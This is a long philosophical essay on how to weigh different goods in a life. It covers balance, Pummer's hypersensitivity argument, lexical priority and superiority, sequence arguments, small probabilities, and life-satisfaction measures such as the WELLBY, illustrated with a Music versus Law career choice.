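Thomas Hurka gave the best-known defence of balance, in 1987. He thought that in the best lives, activities are spread across different goods, and that a person of modest achievements can achieve this balance as well as Leonardo da Vinci did. Hammerton, in *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, supports the idea by comparing an exceptional moral leader, who has little time for knowledge, art or close relationships, with someone who does moderately well in all of these areas. The two lives contain the same total quantity of goods, but Hammerton judges that the well-rounded life is better for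 the person living it.

Many readers will agree, but the example doesn't separate balance from diminishing returns. If the leader scores 9, 1, 1 and 1 on four goods and the well-rounded person scores 3 on each, both total 12. But if we take square roots to represent diminishing returns, the leader's total is 6 and the well-rounded person's is 6.9. The comparison supports a separate value of balance only if the equal totals already allow for diminishing returns, and it is doubtful that people judge the example on that assumption. Hurka's own account has much the same problem. It holds that the worth of an extra unit of one good compared with another depends on how much of each the person already has, but this is also true if the value of a life is just a sum of concave functions.

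Hurka also held that a balanced life can be better than a lopsided one with a larger total. Hammerton finds it plausible that a life with 5 of each of two goods could be better than one with 3 and 8, but more controversial that it could be better than one with 5 and 10, since the latter has as much of one good and more of the other. Diminishing returns never imply the more controversial claim, because each further unit still adds something. The penalty formula implies it whenever k is greater than 1, which is a good reason to keep k lower.

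Even if balance is good, aiming at it may be unwise. Someone who divides their time among many pursuits may do none of them well, a problem Hurka called the "dilettante's disadvantage". He weighed this against the "costs of concentration" and concluded that for most people the best life is moderately specialised. Much of this depends on facts about time and talent. A violinist who gives up an hour of practice a day might lose a tenth of their achievement or most of it, and they can't work out which from a formula for combining the goods.

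Charles Darwin told one of his daughters that if he could live again, he would read a few lines of poetry every day. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought it would have been a mistake for Darwin to spend some of his short working day on other things, and asked who would give up the discovery of the origin of species so that Darwin could go on enjoying Wordsworth. Hammerton thinks each was right about something different, because a life's *meaning* depends on the quantity of certain goods in it, while its well-being also depends on their balance. Darwin's single-mindedness may have made his life more meaningful but less good for him, especially since he had the idea of natural selection early and could probably have read poetry without giving up the discovery.

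This explains why people admire lopsided lives such as Marie Curie's or Albert Einstein's without necessarily wanting to live them. It answers Rashdall less convincingly, who wrote that specialising also served what was best in Darwin's own nature. Someone who thinks that great achievement is worth the sacrifices it requires of the achiever can reject Hammerton's diagnosis. The distinction is still a useful check on the choice between Music and Law. A person who chooses Music because it would make their life more significant may no longer be asking how well their life would go for them.

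### Pummer's lopsided lives

Some lopsided lives raise a problem for pluralism. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) considers lives with very little pleasure, a lot of pain, and a great deal of knowledge, friendship and other goods. Pummer starts from the claim that a life without pleasure can't have positive well-being, whatever else it contains ("No Pleasure, No Well-Being"). Philosophers disagree about this claim. Sarch, for instance, thinks a successful but joyless life contains a small amount of well-being.

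Pummer therefore relies on a weaker claim, "Enough Pain, Limited Well-Being". On this claim, there is some amount of pain P and some finite level of well-being L such that a life with no pleasure and at least P of pain can never rise above L, no matter how much of the other goods it contains. Hedonism implies this automatically, but a pluralist theory has to be formulated to accommodate it.

The most direct way is to apply the limit only to lives with at least P of pain, and to let lives with less rise to any level if they contain enough of the other goods. Pummer then compares two lives, C and D. Neither contains any pleasure, and they are alike except that D contains exactly P of pain and C contains one drop less. If we add knowledge and friendship to both lives in equal, ever larger amounts, C's well-being rises without limit while D's never rises above L, so the drop of pain can make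 an arbitrarily large difference to well-being.

Pummer calls this *hypersensitivity* and finds it very hard to believe. Small differences can matter a great deal when they cause larger ones, as when running slightly faster wins a race, but C and D differ only in the drop of pain.

The product rule gives a simple example of the same problem. Suppose two lives each have a million units of friendship and a million of achievement, but one has no pleasure and the other has 0.001 of a unit. The geometric mean is 0 for the first life and 1,000 for the second. Adding more friendship and achievement to both lives would widen the gap without limit.

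A pluralist might reply that there is no exact amount P at which the limit begins to apply. Pummer answers that this helps only on some theories of vagueness. *Epistemicists* think vague terms have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so there would still be a pair of lives like C and D. *Supervaluationists* think a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise. Each way draws a sharp boundary somewhere, so it would still be true that such a pair exists. Pummer leaves open whether some other theory of vagueness could help.

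Adding conditions does not help either. A pluralist could say that a life escapes the limit only if it also contains enough pleasure, or only if a certain amount of pleasure accompanies each of its other goods. But each condition creates a new threshold, and Pummer constructs new pairs of lives on either side of it.

The remaining option is to put limits on every life. Pummer doubts that there is a limit to how much knowledge or friendship a life could contain, since a possible being might live for any length of time. But there could be a limit to how much these goods *contribute* to well-being, which a life gradually approaches as it gains more of them. Pummer gives the example of four painless lives, each with 100 units of pleasure. With 5 units of other goods, those goods contribute 300, and with 200 units they contribute 999. With 500 units they contribute 999.99, and with 20,000,000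 units they contribute 999.999. Pummer finds it implausible that an enormous difference in friendship and knowledge matters so little between the last two lives when a much smaller difference matters so much between the first two.

This pattern is diminishing marginal value with a ceiling. Diminishing returns alone don't satisfy Pummer's constraint, because functions such as the square root and the logarithm have diminishing returns but still grow without limit. But a pluralist can accept a ceiling that falls smoothly as pain increases and rises smoothly with pleasure. C and D would then have almost the same ceiling and almost the same well-being. The drawback is that extra friendship eventually adds almost nothing. This is a real drawback, but a modest one if the ceiling has little effect until far beyond the range of human lives, where intuitions about twenty million units of friendship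 and knowledge are weak evidence. Pummer says that ceilings lead to a further kind of hypersensitivity, concerning what counts as a single life, but he doesn't defend this claim in the chapter.

One could also deny the constraint. A long life might contain P of pain in its first years and then centuries of friendship and discovery, and it is not obvious that its value must be limited. Pummer therefore adds a constraint that seems harder to deny: a life with no pleasure and at least P of pain *at every moment* can't rise above some finite limit. A pluralist can reply that someone in agony every second could hardly have much friendship or knowledge, so no special limit on their value is needed. In response, Pummer imagines a pleasant life full of other goods, then replaces every pleasant feeling with a painful one and leaves the rest intact. Pummer admits that this will not persuade anyone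 who doubts that such a swap is possible. The swap also weakens the constraint's appeal, since constant agony seems ruinous largely because it leaves no attention for anything else.

Pummer concludes that hedonism may be easier to accept than either hypersensitivity or the denial of the later constraint. Eden Lin, a defender of pluralism, has written what Pummer calls a good reply, and Pummer's answer depends partly on the undeveloped claim about single lives. Hedonists face a similar problem. They may want to say that a life of very faint pleasure, however long, could never be better than a thousand years of ecstasy, but then they must either draw a sharp line between faint and stronger pleasures or cap what duration can contribute. Pummer replies that it is more plausible for a hedonist to give up that claim than for a pluralist to give up the constraints on pain.

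The argument shows that a pluralist can't accept Pummer's constraints, reject hypersensitivity and also let the other goods contribute without limit, unless an unusual theory of vagueness is right. Its case for hedonism is much weaker. A gradual ceiling is awkward to accept, but hedonism implies that a life of real friendship and knowledge is no better than a perfect simulation of it, which many people will find harder to believe.

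## Giving one good priority over any amount of another

Most of the rules so far let a large enough gain in one good make up for a loss of another. Many philosophers have thought that some goods are exceptions. They might say, for example, that no amount of trivial pleasure could make up for losing one's autonomy. This idea comes in three versions, which differ in strength.

*Lexical priority* means comparing options on the first good and using the second only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letters of two words affect their order only if the first letters match. *Strong superiority* means that any amount of good A, however small, is better than any amount of good B, however large. *Weak superiority* means that some amount of A is better than any amount of B, however large. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) traces the distinction between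 strong and weak superiority to James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986). Griffin called the strong kind "trumping" and the weak kind "discontinuity".

Lexical priority is the most demanding of the three. Suppose that having even a little friendship is worth more than any amount of pleasure, but that additional friendship adds much less value. Friendship is then strongly superior to pleasure. But someone who already has friends might be better off giving up a little friendship for a lot of pleasure, which lexical priority forbids. Music and Law both contain some of every good, so strong superiority doesn't by itself settle the choice between them.

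Priority can also depend on how much of each good a person already has. In an appendix to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's *Millian Superiorities* (2005), John Broome and Rabinowicz give the example of nourishment and entertainment. When food is scarce, any improvement in nourishment may matter more than any change in entertainment, and the reverse may hold when food is plentiful. Lexical priority requires the same good to come first whatever amounts the person starts with.

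### Higher pleasures, virtue and very long lives

John Stuart Mill held that one pleasure is superior in quality to another if people who know both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other "which their nature is capable of". As Gibbs (1986) recounts, Mill thought it unquestionable that such people prefer the pleasures of the intellect, feelings and imagination to purely physical ones, even though they know that the higher pleasures bring more discontent.

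The test doesn't show that one pleasure has priority over any amount of another. People are capable of only so much physical pleasure, so their refusal to trade is no evidence about unlimited amounts. And someone who would never give up reading altogether might still give up one evening with a book for a good dinner. That pattern fits weak superiority, or merely a high rate of exchange. Saunders argues in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* that Mill's view doesn't require lexical priority, and that people can trade the quality of pleasures against their quantity, as they do with wine.

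In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross made the stronger claim that probably "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue", because virtue starts higher on the scale of value than pleasure ever reaches. Ross was writing about what is good rather than what is good for a person, but someone could hold the same view about prudential value.

His main argument for the value of virtue doesn't support this ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he imagined two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other of vicious people. The virtuous world has more disease, which cancels out the extra pleasure that virtuous people tend to produce. If the virtuous world is still better, virtue is good in itself. But since both worlds have the same amount of pleasure, comparing them gives no evidence about how much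 pleasure virtue outweighs.

In *Moral Goodness*, Ross later distinguished things worthy of admiration, such as virtue, from things worthy of satisfaction, such as pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this allowed him to say that virtue is always the greater good while pleasure is still good in itself. But if virtue and pleasure are good in different senses, anyone who ranks one above the other has to say in what respect it is greater, and so needs a covering consideration that applies to both.

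Other arguments compare a rich life of ordinary length with a dull one of enormous length. In 1927 J. M. E. McTaggart considered an oyster-like life, barely conscious and with only slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that such a life, if long enough, would be better than a million years rich in knowledge, love and pleasure. He knew that many people would find this conclusion repugnant, but he accepted it.

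Roger Crisp turned the case into a choice in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), in a passage that BLTC Research reproduces. An angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like, while Haydn will still die at 77. If Bentham was right about pleasure, the oyster's life must be the better choice if it is long enough. *Theories of Well-being* reports that many people would refuse the oyster's life at any length, but doesn't treat this as a decisive objection, since others accept that a long enough oyster life would be better.

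Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, compared two futures he might have. In the "Century of Ecstasy", he would live for another 100 years of extremely high quality. In the "Drab Eternity", he would live forever with nothing bad in his life, but the only good things would be muzak and potatoes. Each drab day would be worth living, yet Parfit thought no number of them could be as good for him as the century. Henry Sidgwick had objected to Mill that any comparison of the quality of pleasures must come down to a comparison of quantity. Parfit replied that this would be true if the value of all pleasures lay on one scale, but he denied that it does.

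These cases support weak superiority at most. A century of ecstasy may be better than an eternity of muzak even if a single minute of ecstasy would not be. Griffin similarly thought that fifty years at a very high level outrank any number of years barely worth living. We also have some reason to distrust the intuitions, because it is hard to imagine a million drab years without imagining boredom, even though the cases stipulate that the last day is as pleasant as the first.

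### Putting one good first for Music and Law

Lexical priority makes the choice between Music and Law easy. Law wins if friendship comes first (6 to 3) or if pleasure does (5 to 4), and Music wins if achievement comes first (9 to 4). If Teaching is also available, it wins when pleasure comes first, so each of the three careers is best on one good. The rule needs no weights or units, because it uses only the order of the scores for each good. But the result depends on which good comes first, and that can't be determined from the scores.

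The size of a lead makes no difference either. If Music scored 4.1 for achievement and Law scored 4, an achievement-first rule would still choose Music, even if Music came with no friends. An obvious repair is to treat a lead of one point or less as a tie. Unfortunately, this can make the ranking circular. Consider three careers that differ only in achievement and friendship:

| | Achievement | Friendship |
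|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 2 |
| Z | 4 | 3 |

X and Y count as tied on achievement, so friendship decides between them, and Y wins. Z beats Y in the same way. But X leads Z by two points on achievement, so X beats Z.

A milder rule gives a good priority only up to a minimum level. Suppose friendship comes first until it reaches 4, after which the scores add up. Law meets the minimum and Music doesn't, so Law wins. If the minimum is 3, both careers meet it, and Music wins by 16 to 15. This rule is closer to the way many people talk about their lives, since they often want enough of one thing before they think about anything else. Its weakness is that one point on the friendship scale can decide the choice.

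### An ordering that no formula can express

Lexical priority over two continuous goods gives a complete and transitive ordering, as any single overall score does, but no assignment of real numbers can represent it. Gérard Debreu gave this example in 1954, before he proved his theorem about additive rules.

To see why, suppose that achievement has priority over any amount of friendship, and that each can take any value from 0 to 10. Suppose also that some function u always gives the better life a higher number.

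1. Pick a level of achievement, a. A life with achievement a and friendship 1 is better than a life with achievement a and friendship 0, so u gives it a higher number. There is always a fraction between two different real numbers. Choose one that lies between these two and call it r(a).
2. Now pick a higher level of achievement, b, and choose r(b) in the same way. A life with achievement b and no friendship is better than a life with achievement a and friendship 1. Both numbers for b are therefore higher than both numbers for a, so r(b) is greater than r(a).
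3. Every level of achievement therefore has a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 10 than there are fractions, as Georg Cantor proved, so this is impossible and u can't exist.

Lexical priority satisfies the independence condition that Debreu's theorem requires. But it allows sudden jumps in ranking, because the slightest rise in achievement lifts a life above others with far more friendship.

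The problem disappears if the goods come in steps. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that real numbers can represent any complete and transitive ordering that has no more levels than there are whole numbers. Suppose each good is scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10. Weights of 121 for achievement, 11 for friendship and 1 for pleasure give the goods priority in that order. A one-point lead on achievement is worth 121, while the largest possible leads on the other two goods add up to only 120. So on a questionnaire with whole-number answers, lexical priority ranks careers exactly as a weighted sum with very unequal weights does.

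### Superiority with finite values

A can be superior to B without being infinitely valuable by comparison, though people often assume otherwise. This is possible if B has diminishing marginal value with a ceiling. If every unit of B added the same amount, enough units would eventually exceed any finite value, so A would have to be infinitely valuable by comparison.

Suppose the first unit of B is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and the nth 1/2^n. Then n units are worth 1 − 1/2^n in total, which is always less than 1. If each unit of A is worth 1, a single unit is better than any amount of B, so A is strongly superior. If each unit of A is worth 0.4, one unit of A is worth less than the first unit of B, but three units are worth 1.2, more than any amount of B. A is then weakly superior but not strongly superior. Every value is finite, and more of B is always better than less.

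Even hedonists can use this approach. Jonathan Riley has argued that a hedonist who recognises no differences in the quality of pleasures must add their values, since each unit of pleasure contributes as much as any other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that Riley confuses two kinds of contribution. Each of n equal units of pleasure in a life can be credited with 1/n of the total value, but the total need not rise by the same amount with each added unit. Hedonists can therefore cap what a long stretch of mild pleasure contributes.

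Griffin said that no amount of the lower good adds up to the value of the higher one, even if each additional unit of the lower good is worth as much as the last. Anyone who agrees with him can't appeal to a ceiling on the lower good's total value, and may need values that are infinite or lexically ordered.

### The sequence argument

The main objection to superiority relies on a series of small changes. A life of 100 years of ecstasy could be made ten times longer, with the quality of each day reduced very slightly. Most people would probably consider this an improvement. Repeating this kind of change eventually produces an immensely long life of nothing but muzak and potatoes. If each life is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the last life is better than the first, so ecstasy is not superior to muzak.

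Parfit acknowledged this problem. Mozart and muzak seem to belong to different categories, but Haydn is not far below Mozart, other music is not far below Haydn, and so on smoothly down to muzak. So he thought it might be hard to defend the view that the best things are worth more than any amount of what is nearly as good.

Jesper Ryberg argued in 2002 that if the first item in such a series is superior to the last, some item must be superior to its immediate neighbour. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz showed that this is true for weak superiority but false for strong superiority. Their counterexample has three goods whose first units are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit adds half as much as the one before.

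| | One unit | Two units | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Second good | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Third good | 2 | 3 | 4 |

One unit of the first good is worth 5, and no amount of the third is worth more than 4, so the first is strongly superior to the third. But the first is not strongly superior to the second, because three units of the second are worth 5.25, more than one unit of the first. Nor is the second strongly superior to the third, because three units of the third are worth 3.5, more than one unit of the second. Each good is still weakly superior to the next, because two units of the first are worth more than any amount of the second, and two units of the second are worth more than any amount of the third.

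Weak superiority between neighbours is unavoidable if "at least as good as" is complete and transitive. Suppose some amount of good A, say m units, is better than any amount of good C, and let B lie between them. If m units of A are also better than any amount of B, A is weakly superior to B. Otherwise, some amount of B is at least as good as m units of A and therefore better than any amount of C, so B is weakly superior to C. In a longer series, one can repeat this reasoning until it reaches a pair of neighbours.

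In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding (2020) applies the results to suffering. Suppose three seconds of torture are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. In a series of one stubbed toe, then one, two and three seconds of torture, enough of each item is worse than the next item, yet no number of stubbed toes is as bad as three seconds of torture. This refutes the claim that strong superiority must appear somewhere between neighbours. It does less to remove the original worry, because the series jumps straight from a stubbed toe to torture. If we fill that gap with a long series of gradually worsening pains, enough of some pain in the series must still be worse than any amount of the pain just below it.

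Avoiding strong superiority also requires giving up the principle that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good always leaves the whole at least as good. If that principle holds, strong superiority must appear between some pair of neighbours, and any weak superiority is also strong. Giving up the principle is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because it applies to single units of a good and so fails whenever a good's contribution has a ceiling, even if different goods contribute entirely separately.

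A defender of superiority has to accept that, at some point in the series, enough of one quality of life is better than any amount of a barely lower quality. But the difference in value can be small. Suppose that as a life gets longer, its value approaches but never reaches the quality of its days, on a scale up to 100. Then a long enough life of quality 100 is better than every life of quality 99, but it is never better than a very long one by much more than one point.

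The more serious problem is that another century of ecstasy eventually adds almost nothing to even the best lives if the value of ecstasy has a ceiling too. Without that ceiling, some slight drop in quality will make an unlimited difference, which is the hypersensitivity that Pummer objected to.

In their 2005 article, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagreed about whether to reject superiority or to accept that it need not involve a radical difference in value. Ten years later they suggested that the answer might vary. They found weak superiority hard to believe between pleasures of almost the same intensity, but less of a problem for objective lists. That seems right for Parfit's musical example, where Haydn has merits that Mozart lacks and more of one may not replace the other. Their suggestion helps less with mild and intense pleasures, where neighbouring pleasures differ only in degree.

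### Parity as the break in the sequence

Parfit returned to the problem in 2016 and proposed that many comparisons of value are imprecise. He argued that a zone of "imprecisely equal" outcomes separates the best outcomes from those they are superior to, which makes the transition gradual. Chang (2021), in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, objects that if two outcomes in the zone are equal in any sense, a big enough improvement to the second should make it better than the first. One could then rebuild the series with larger improvements, and the abrupt break would return.

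Chang proposes instead that some neighbours in the series are on a par, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. The main example is about populations. A world of 1,000 people at quality 99 is worse than a world of 1,000 people at quality 100. Raising the first world's population to 1,500 makes up for the lower quality, but only enough to put the two worlds on a par. If they were equally good, adding one more person would make the larger world better, but it doesn't. Likewise, a longer life of slightly lower quality could be on a par with a shorter one. If any step in the series is not an improvement, it no longer follows that the last life is better than the first.

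This preserves part of the idea behind the sequence argument. A large gain in quantity can still compensate for a small loss of quality, if compensation means making the new option comparable to the old one and not worse than it. Chang thinks no rival solution can preserve this.

But parity doesn't remove the break entirely. If enough extra quantity could always turn parity into betterness, one could rebuild the series with larger gains in quantity, as Chang suggests doing against Parfit. So at some point in the series, no amount of the slightly lower quality can be *better* than a certain amount of the higher one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reach the same conclusion by proving a version of their result that doesn't assume completeness. Chang accepts that even a huge increase in quantity may fail to make an option better, and points out that doubling a number of "crummy lives" is not obviously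 better than the original number at a slightly higher quality. Parity does make the break gentler, because unlimited amounts of the lower quality need not be *worse* than that amount of the higher one.

Chang also argues that superiority can't be the general solution, because some sequences lead to a false conclusion without involving superiority. In one example, 1,000 people start with excellent lives. Each step slightly lowers everyone's quality of life and adds one person, until 1,050 people have much worse lives. That outcome seems worse than the first, although a vast number of such lives might be better than the original 1,000. The example is not very convincing. If quality falls from 100 to 50 over about fifty steps, the existing people lose roughly 1,000 points in total at the first step, while the added life is worth only 99. The first step is therefore already a change for the worse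 on a simple sum, and neither superiority nor parity is needed to stop the sequence.

### Tiny chances of the higher good

Careers seldom have guaranteed results, so a rule for choosing one has to account for probabilities. A natural extension of lexical priority compares options first on *expected* achievement, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a lawyer with Law's scores could join a scheme that has a one-in-a-million chance of adding a point of achievement, but would certainly lose all their friends by joining. Expected achievement rises from 4 to 4.000001, so under an achievement-first rule the lawyer should join. And since almost any choice slightly changes the chance of achievement, options would hardly ever tie on expected achievement, and friendship would hardly ever affect the decision.

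Treating achievement as infinitely valuable would be worse than giving it lexical priority. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that any chance of an infinitely valuable prize has infinite expected value, so a 1% chance would be as good as a 99% chance. Lexical priority ranks the larger chance higher, but it still lets the smallest chance of the higher good outweigh any certain amount of the lower one.

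A defender could ignore chances below some threshold, such as one in 1,000. That blocks the lawyer's scheme, but small risks add up. Suppose a young musician runs a one-in-10,000 risk of ruining their career each day they skip practice to see friends. Each day's risk is below the threshold, so under this rule they should ignore it. But if they skip practice every day for thirty years, the chance of ruin is about two-thirds. The musician could judge the whole thirty years as one choice, but then the advice would depend on how they divide up their decisions. A threshold also doesn't help with chances just above it, since a one-in-500 chance of an extra point of achievement would still justify giving up every friend.

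Another reply is to discount small chances instead of ignoring them, for example by squaring every probability. A chance of one in a million then counts as one in a trillion. Under lexical priority this makes no difference, because even a tiny advantage on the higher good decides the choice. Discounting changes the result only if it reduces the chance to zero, which brings back the threshold, or if the higher good has a finite value on the same scale as the lower one.

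With finite values, ordinary averaging already gives tiny chances little weight. For example, weights of 121, 11 and 1 put achievement first whenever the scores are certain whole numbers. But a one-in-a-million chance of an extra point of achievement is worth only 0.000121, while the lawyer's six points of friendship are worth 66. To justify giving up those friends, the chance of the extra point would have to exceed about 55%.

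## Using life satisfaction as a common currency

Most of the rules so far need weights, and lexical priority needs a ranking of the goods. One proposal is to get the weights from people's own judgements about their lives. Researchers ask many people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, estimate how much each good affects their answers, and work out rates of exchange from the estimates. If an extra point of friendship raises satisfaction twice as much as an extra point of achievement, friendship gets twice the weight.

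*Life satisfaction* is a person's own overall judgement of how their life is going, usually given on a scale from 0 to 10. Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020), in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, quote the standard equation that economists use to study it:

W = α + βx + ε

W is the rating, and x is a list of circumstances such as income and health. β contains a coefficient for each circumstance, which estimates how much W changes with one more unit of it if the others stay the same. The constant α sets the starting level, and ε covers measurement error and everything the survey missed. Mitchell and Alexandrova describe how *The Origins of Happiness*, by a team of economists connected with the London School of Economics, compiles tables of these coefficients as evidence for policy. Economists also used the framework to assess the costs and benefits of ending the UK's Covid-19 lockdown.

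### From coefficients to a trade-off

Suppose a large survey produced the following result. The numbers are invented.

satisfaction = 2 + 0.4 × ln(income) + 0.05 × (weekly hours with friends)

The equation uses the natural logarithm of income because an extra £1,000 usually matters less to people who already have more. One more hour a week with friends adds 0.05 to satisfaction. Income would have to be e^(0.05/0.4) = 1.133 times as high to add the same amount. The hour is therefore worth a 13% rise in income, about £4,000 a year to someone who earns £30,000 and £8,000 to someone who earns £60,000. On these figures, the person on £30,000 should turn down a job that pays £3,000 more but leaves them one hour less a week with friends.

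This rate is one estimate divided by another, so an error in the income coefficient can change it a lot. If the true coefficient were 0.2, the hour would be worth £8,500 to the person on £30,000. Such errors are easy to make, because cheerful people may find it easier both to earn promotions and to make friends. In a survey that compares different people at one time, the effects of cheerfulness can then look like effects of money or company.

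The same method can supply weights for Music and Law. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a point of pleasure adds 0.3 to satisfaction, a point of friendship 0.2 and a point of achievement 0.1. Music then contributes 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.7 and Law 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 3.1, so Law is better by 0.4 points. But these coefficients are averages. The 0.1 for achievement might come from a population in which achievement adds 0.2 for half the people and nothing for the rest. For the first half, Music is better by 3.6 to 3.5, but the average weights rank Law higher for everyone.

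### The WELLBY

A *WELLBY*, short for "wellbeing-adjusted life year", is one point of life satisfaction on the 0–10 scale for one person for one year. If Law kept its 0.4-point lead throughout a 40-year career, it would be better by 16 WELLBYs.

The UK government uses the WELLBY to compare public projects. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) recommends valuing one at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. A scheme that raised 500 lonely people's satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years would produce 200 WELLBYs, worth £2.6 million. The guidance supplements the government's manual for assessing the costs, benefits and risks of its options, now in its 2026 edition, *The Green Book* (2026). In June 2026 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told the House of Commons that this edition reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing, according to the transcript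 in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

Adding up WELLBYs requires stronger assumptions than finding a rate of exchange within one life. It counts a rise from 2 to 3 the same as a rise from 8 to 9, and it counts one person's point the same as another's. Someone choosing their own career needs only the first assumption.

### Satisfaction as what well-being is

One reason to rely on life satisfaction ratings is the view that well-being consists in life satisfaction. The other is the view that well-being is something else and the ratings indicate it, as a thermometer reading indicates a fever.

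The philosopher L. W. Sumner, a leading defender of the first view, holds that a person's own point of view on their life has authority over whether it is going well. He requires their endorsement to be *authentic*, meaning that it is informed and that nobody has manipulated them into it. Someone who is satisfied only because they don't know their partner is unfaithful is not doing well on Sumner's theory.

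Plant argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that the life satisfaction theory is the same as an older one, the global desire theory. Parfit distinguished *global* desires, which are about one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole, from *local* ones, such as an addict's desire for the next dose. On a global desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that it fulfils the person's global desires. Plant asks how anyone could judge their life as a whole except by comparing it with how they want it to go. If there is no other way, the two theories always agree on how well a life is going.

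Daniel Haybron had distinguished life satisfaction theories from desire theories by saying that satisfaction is a state of mind, while the fulfilment of a desire is a state of the world. If you want there to be cheese on the moon and someone secretly puts it there, your desire is fulfilled but you are no more satisfied. Plant replies that each theory has both mental-state and world-state versions. Sumner requires satisfaction to be informed, which makes it depend on the world, and Heathwood has defended a desire theory on which what counts is believing that you have what you want.

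That reply deals with Haybron's distinction, but it is still doubtful that the two theories are identical. People sometimes judge their lives against what they think they deserve, or what their parents had, and these standards can differ from what they want. In practice, though, both theories tell someone weighing goods to set the weights by their own standards.

Plant makes two main objections to both theories. The first, *automaximisation*, is that if people have authority over how well their lives are going, anyone can have a perfect life by deciding that they have one. Sumner's conditions don't prevent this. A person could decide, freely and with full information, that their life is perfect because two is a prime number. A defender might reply that people can't make sincere judgements at will, just as nobody can decide to believe that it is raining. That makes automaximising harder, but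 someone who sincerely reached the same judgement for the same silly reason would still have a perfect life on these theories.

The second objection is that the theory leaves out too many creatures. A dog can't assess its life as a whole, so on this view burning a dog would not make its life go worse. Plant rejects the reply that well-being is happiness for animals and satisfaction for humans, because some ancestor of ours would then have had a different kind of well-being from its own parents despite being only slightly cleverer. The second objection seems more damaging than the first because it doesn't depend on anyone behaving unusually. It does not count against using satisfaction ratings as an indicator of well-being for adults who can give them.

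### What a rating measures

Haybron doubts that a judgement of life satisfaction measures anything well defined. Lives contain many unlike things, and most people have no settled way of adding them up, so any total is likely to be arbitrary even from their own point of view. He also points out that "satisfied" suggests "good enough", so a person who thinks their life is going badly might still be satisfied with it because things could be worse.

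Plant replies that if people are the authorities on their own lives, they may add things up however they like, and that a theory can be about how well life is going without being about whether it is good enough. These replies help Sumner's theory more than they help anyone looking for weights, because if people add up their lives arbitrarily, a regression on their life satisfaction scores will recover arbitrary weights, however precisely it estimates them.

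Fred Feldman distinguishes *actualist* from *hypotheticalist* theories of life satisfaction, and each faces a problem. On an actualist theory, a person's satisfaction depends on a judgement they actually make about their life as a whole. Most people seldom make one, so a musician absorbed in rehearsals might have no level of satisfaction at all. On a hypotheticalist theory, satisfaction depends on the judgement a person would make if they thought about their life. But thinking about it could change the answer, since a contented person might then remember everything they have put off. A survey always prompts the judgement, so it can't show whether the person had already made it.

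There is still a good practical case for using the life satisfaction question. It takes about 30 seconds to answer, whereas the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one, takes about 40 minutes. It also lets people use their own standards, which matters to anyone who thinks governments should respect those standards. As Plant notes, following Haybron, theories of well-being broadly agree about which lives are better and worse, so an indicator that suits one theory may work for others.

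That agreement is weakest in the cases where the weights matter most. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025) compares two hypothetical people. The first scores 5 for positive feelings, 5 for negative feelings and 9 for life satisfaction, and the second scores 8, 2 and 6 on the same measures. A hedonist will say that the second is better off, and someone who holds a theory like Sumner's will say that the first is. Someone choosing between a hard career they would be proud of and an easier one they would enjoy faces the same disagreement.

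### Whether people choose what would satisfy them

If satisfaction ratings captured everything people care about, people would choose whatever they expected to satisfy them most, at least when thinking only of themselves. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* with 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. They described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would give them more life satisfaction or happiness, depending on the question. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that allowed 6 hours.

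Among people who answered both questions, the two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, and most of the disagreements were in the same direction.

| Choice | Same option for both | Expected more well-being from the first, chose the second | The reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income (Denver) | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Friends or income (Denver) | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Interest or practical career (Cornell) | 62% | 35% | 3% |
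| Apple or orange (Cornell) | 95% | 3% | 2% |

The fruit question was a check on the method, since little besides enjoyment should matter in choosing fruit. The career question is closest to Music and Law. More than a third of the students who saw a difference in happiness expected to be happier following their passion but said they would take the practical path.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of life. Expected happiness was the best single predictor of choices, explaining 38% of the variation on its own. The other eleven together explained 21%, and all twelve explained 41%. When people expected two options to make them equally happy, the expected effects on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status still helped predict which one they chose.

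In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more in their choices than in their predictions of well-being. If choices show what people value, satisfaction regressions give money too little weight and so put too high a price on everything else, including the £4,000 for an hour with friends. But the choices could be mistaken, as people may chase income because it is easy to count. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

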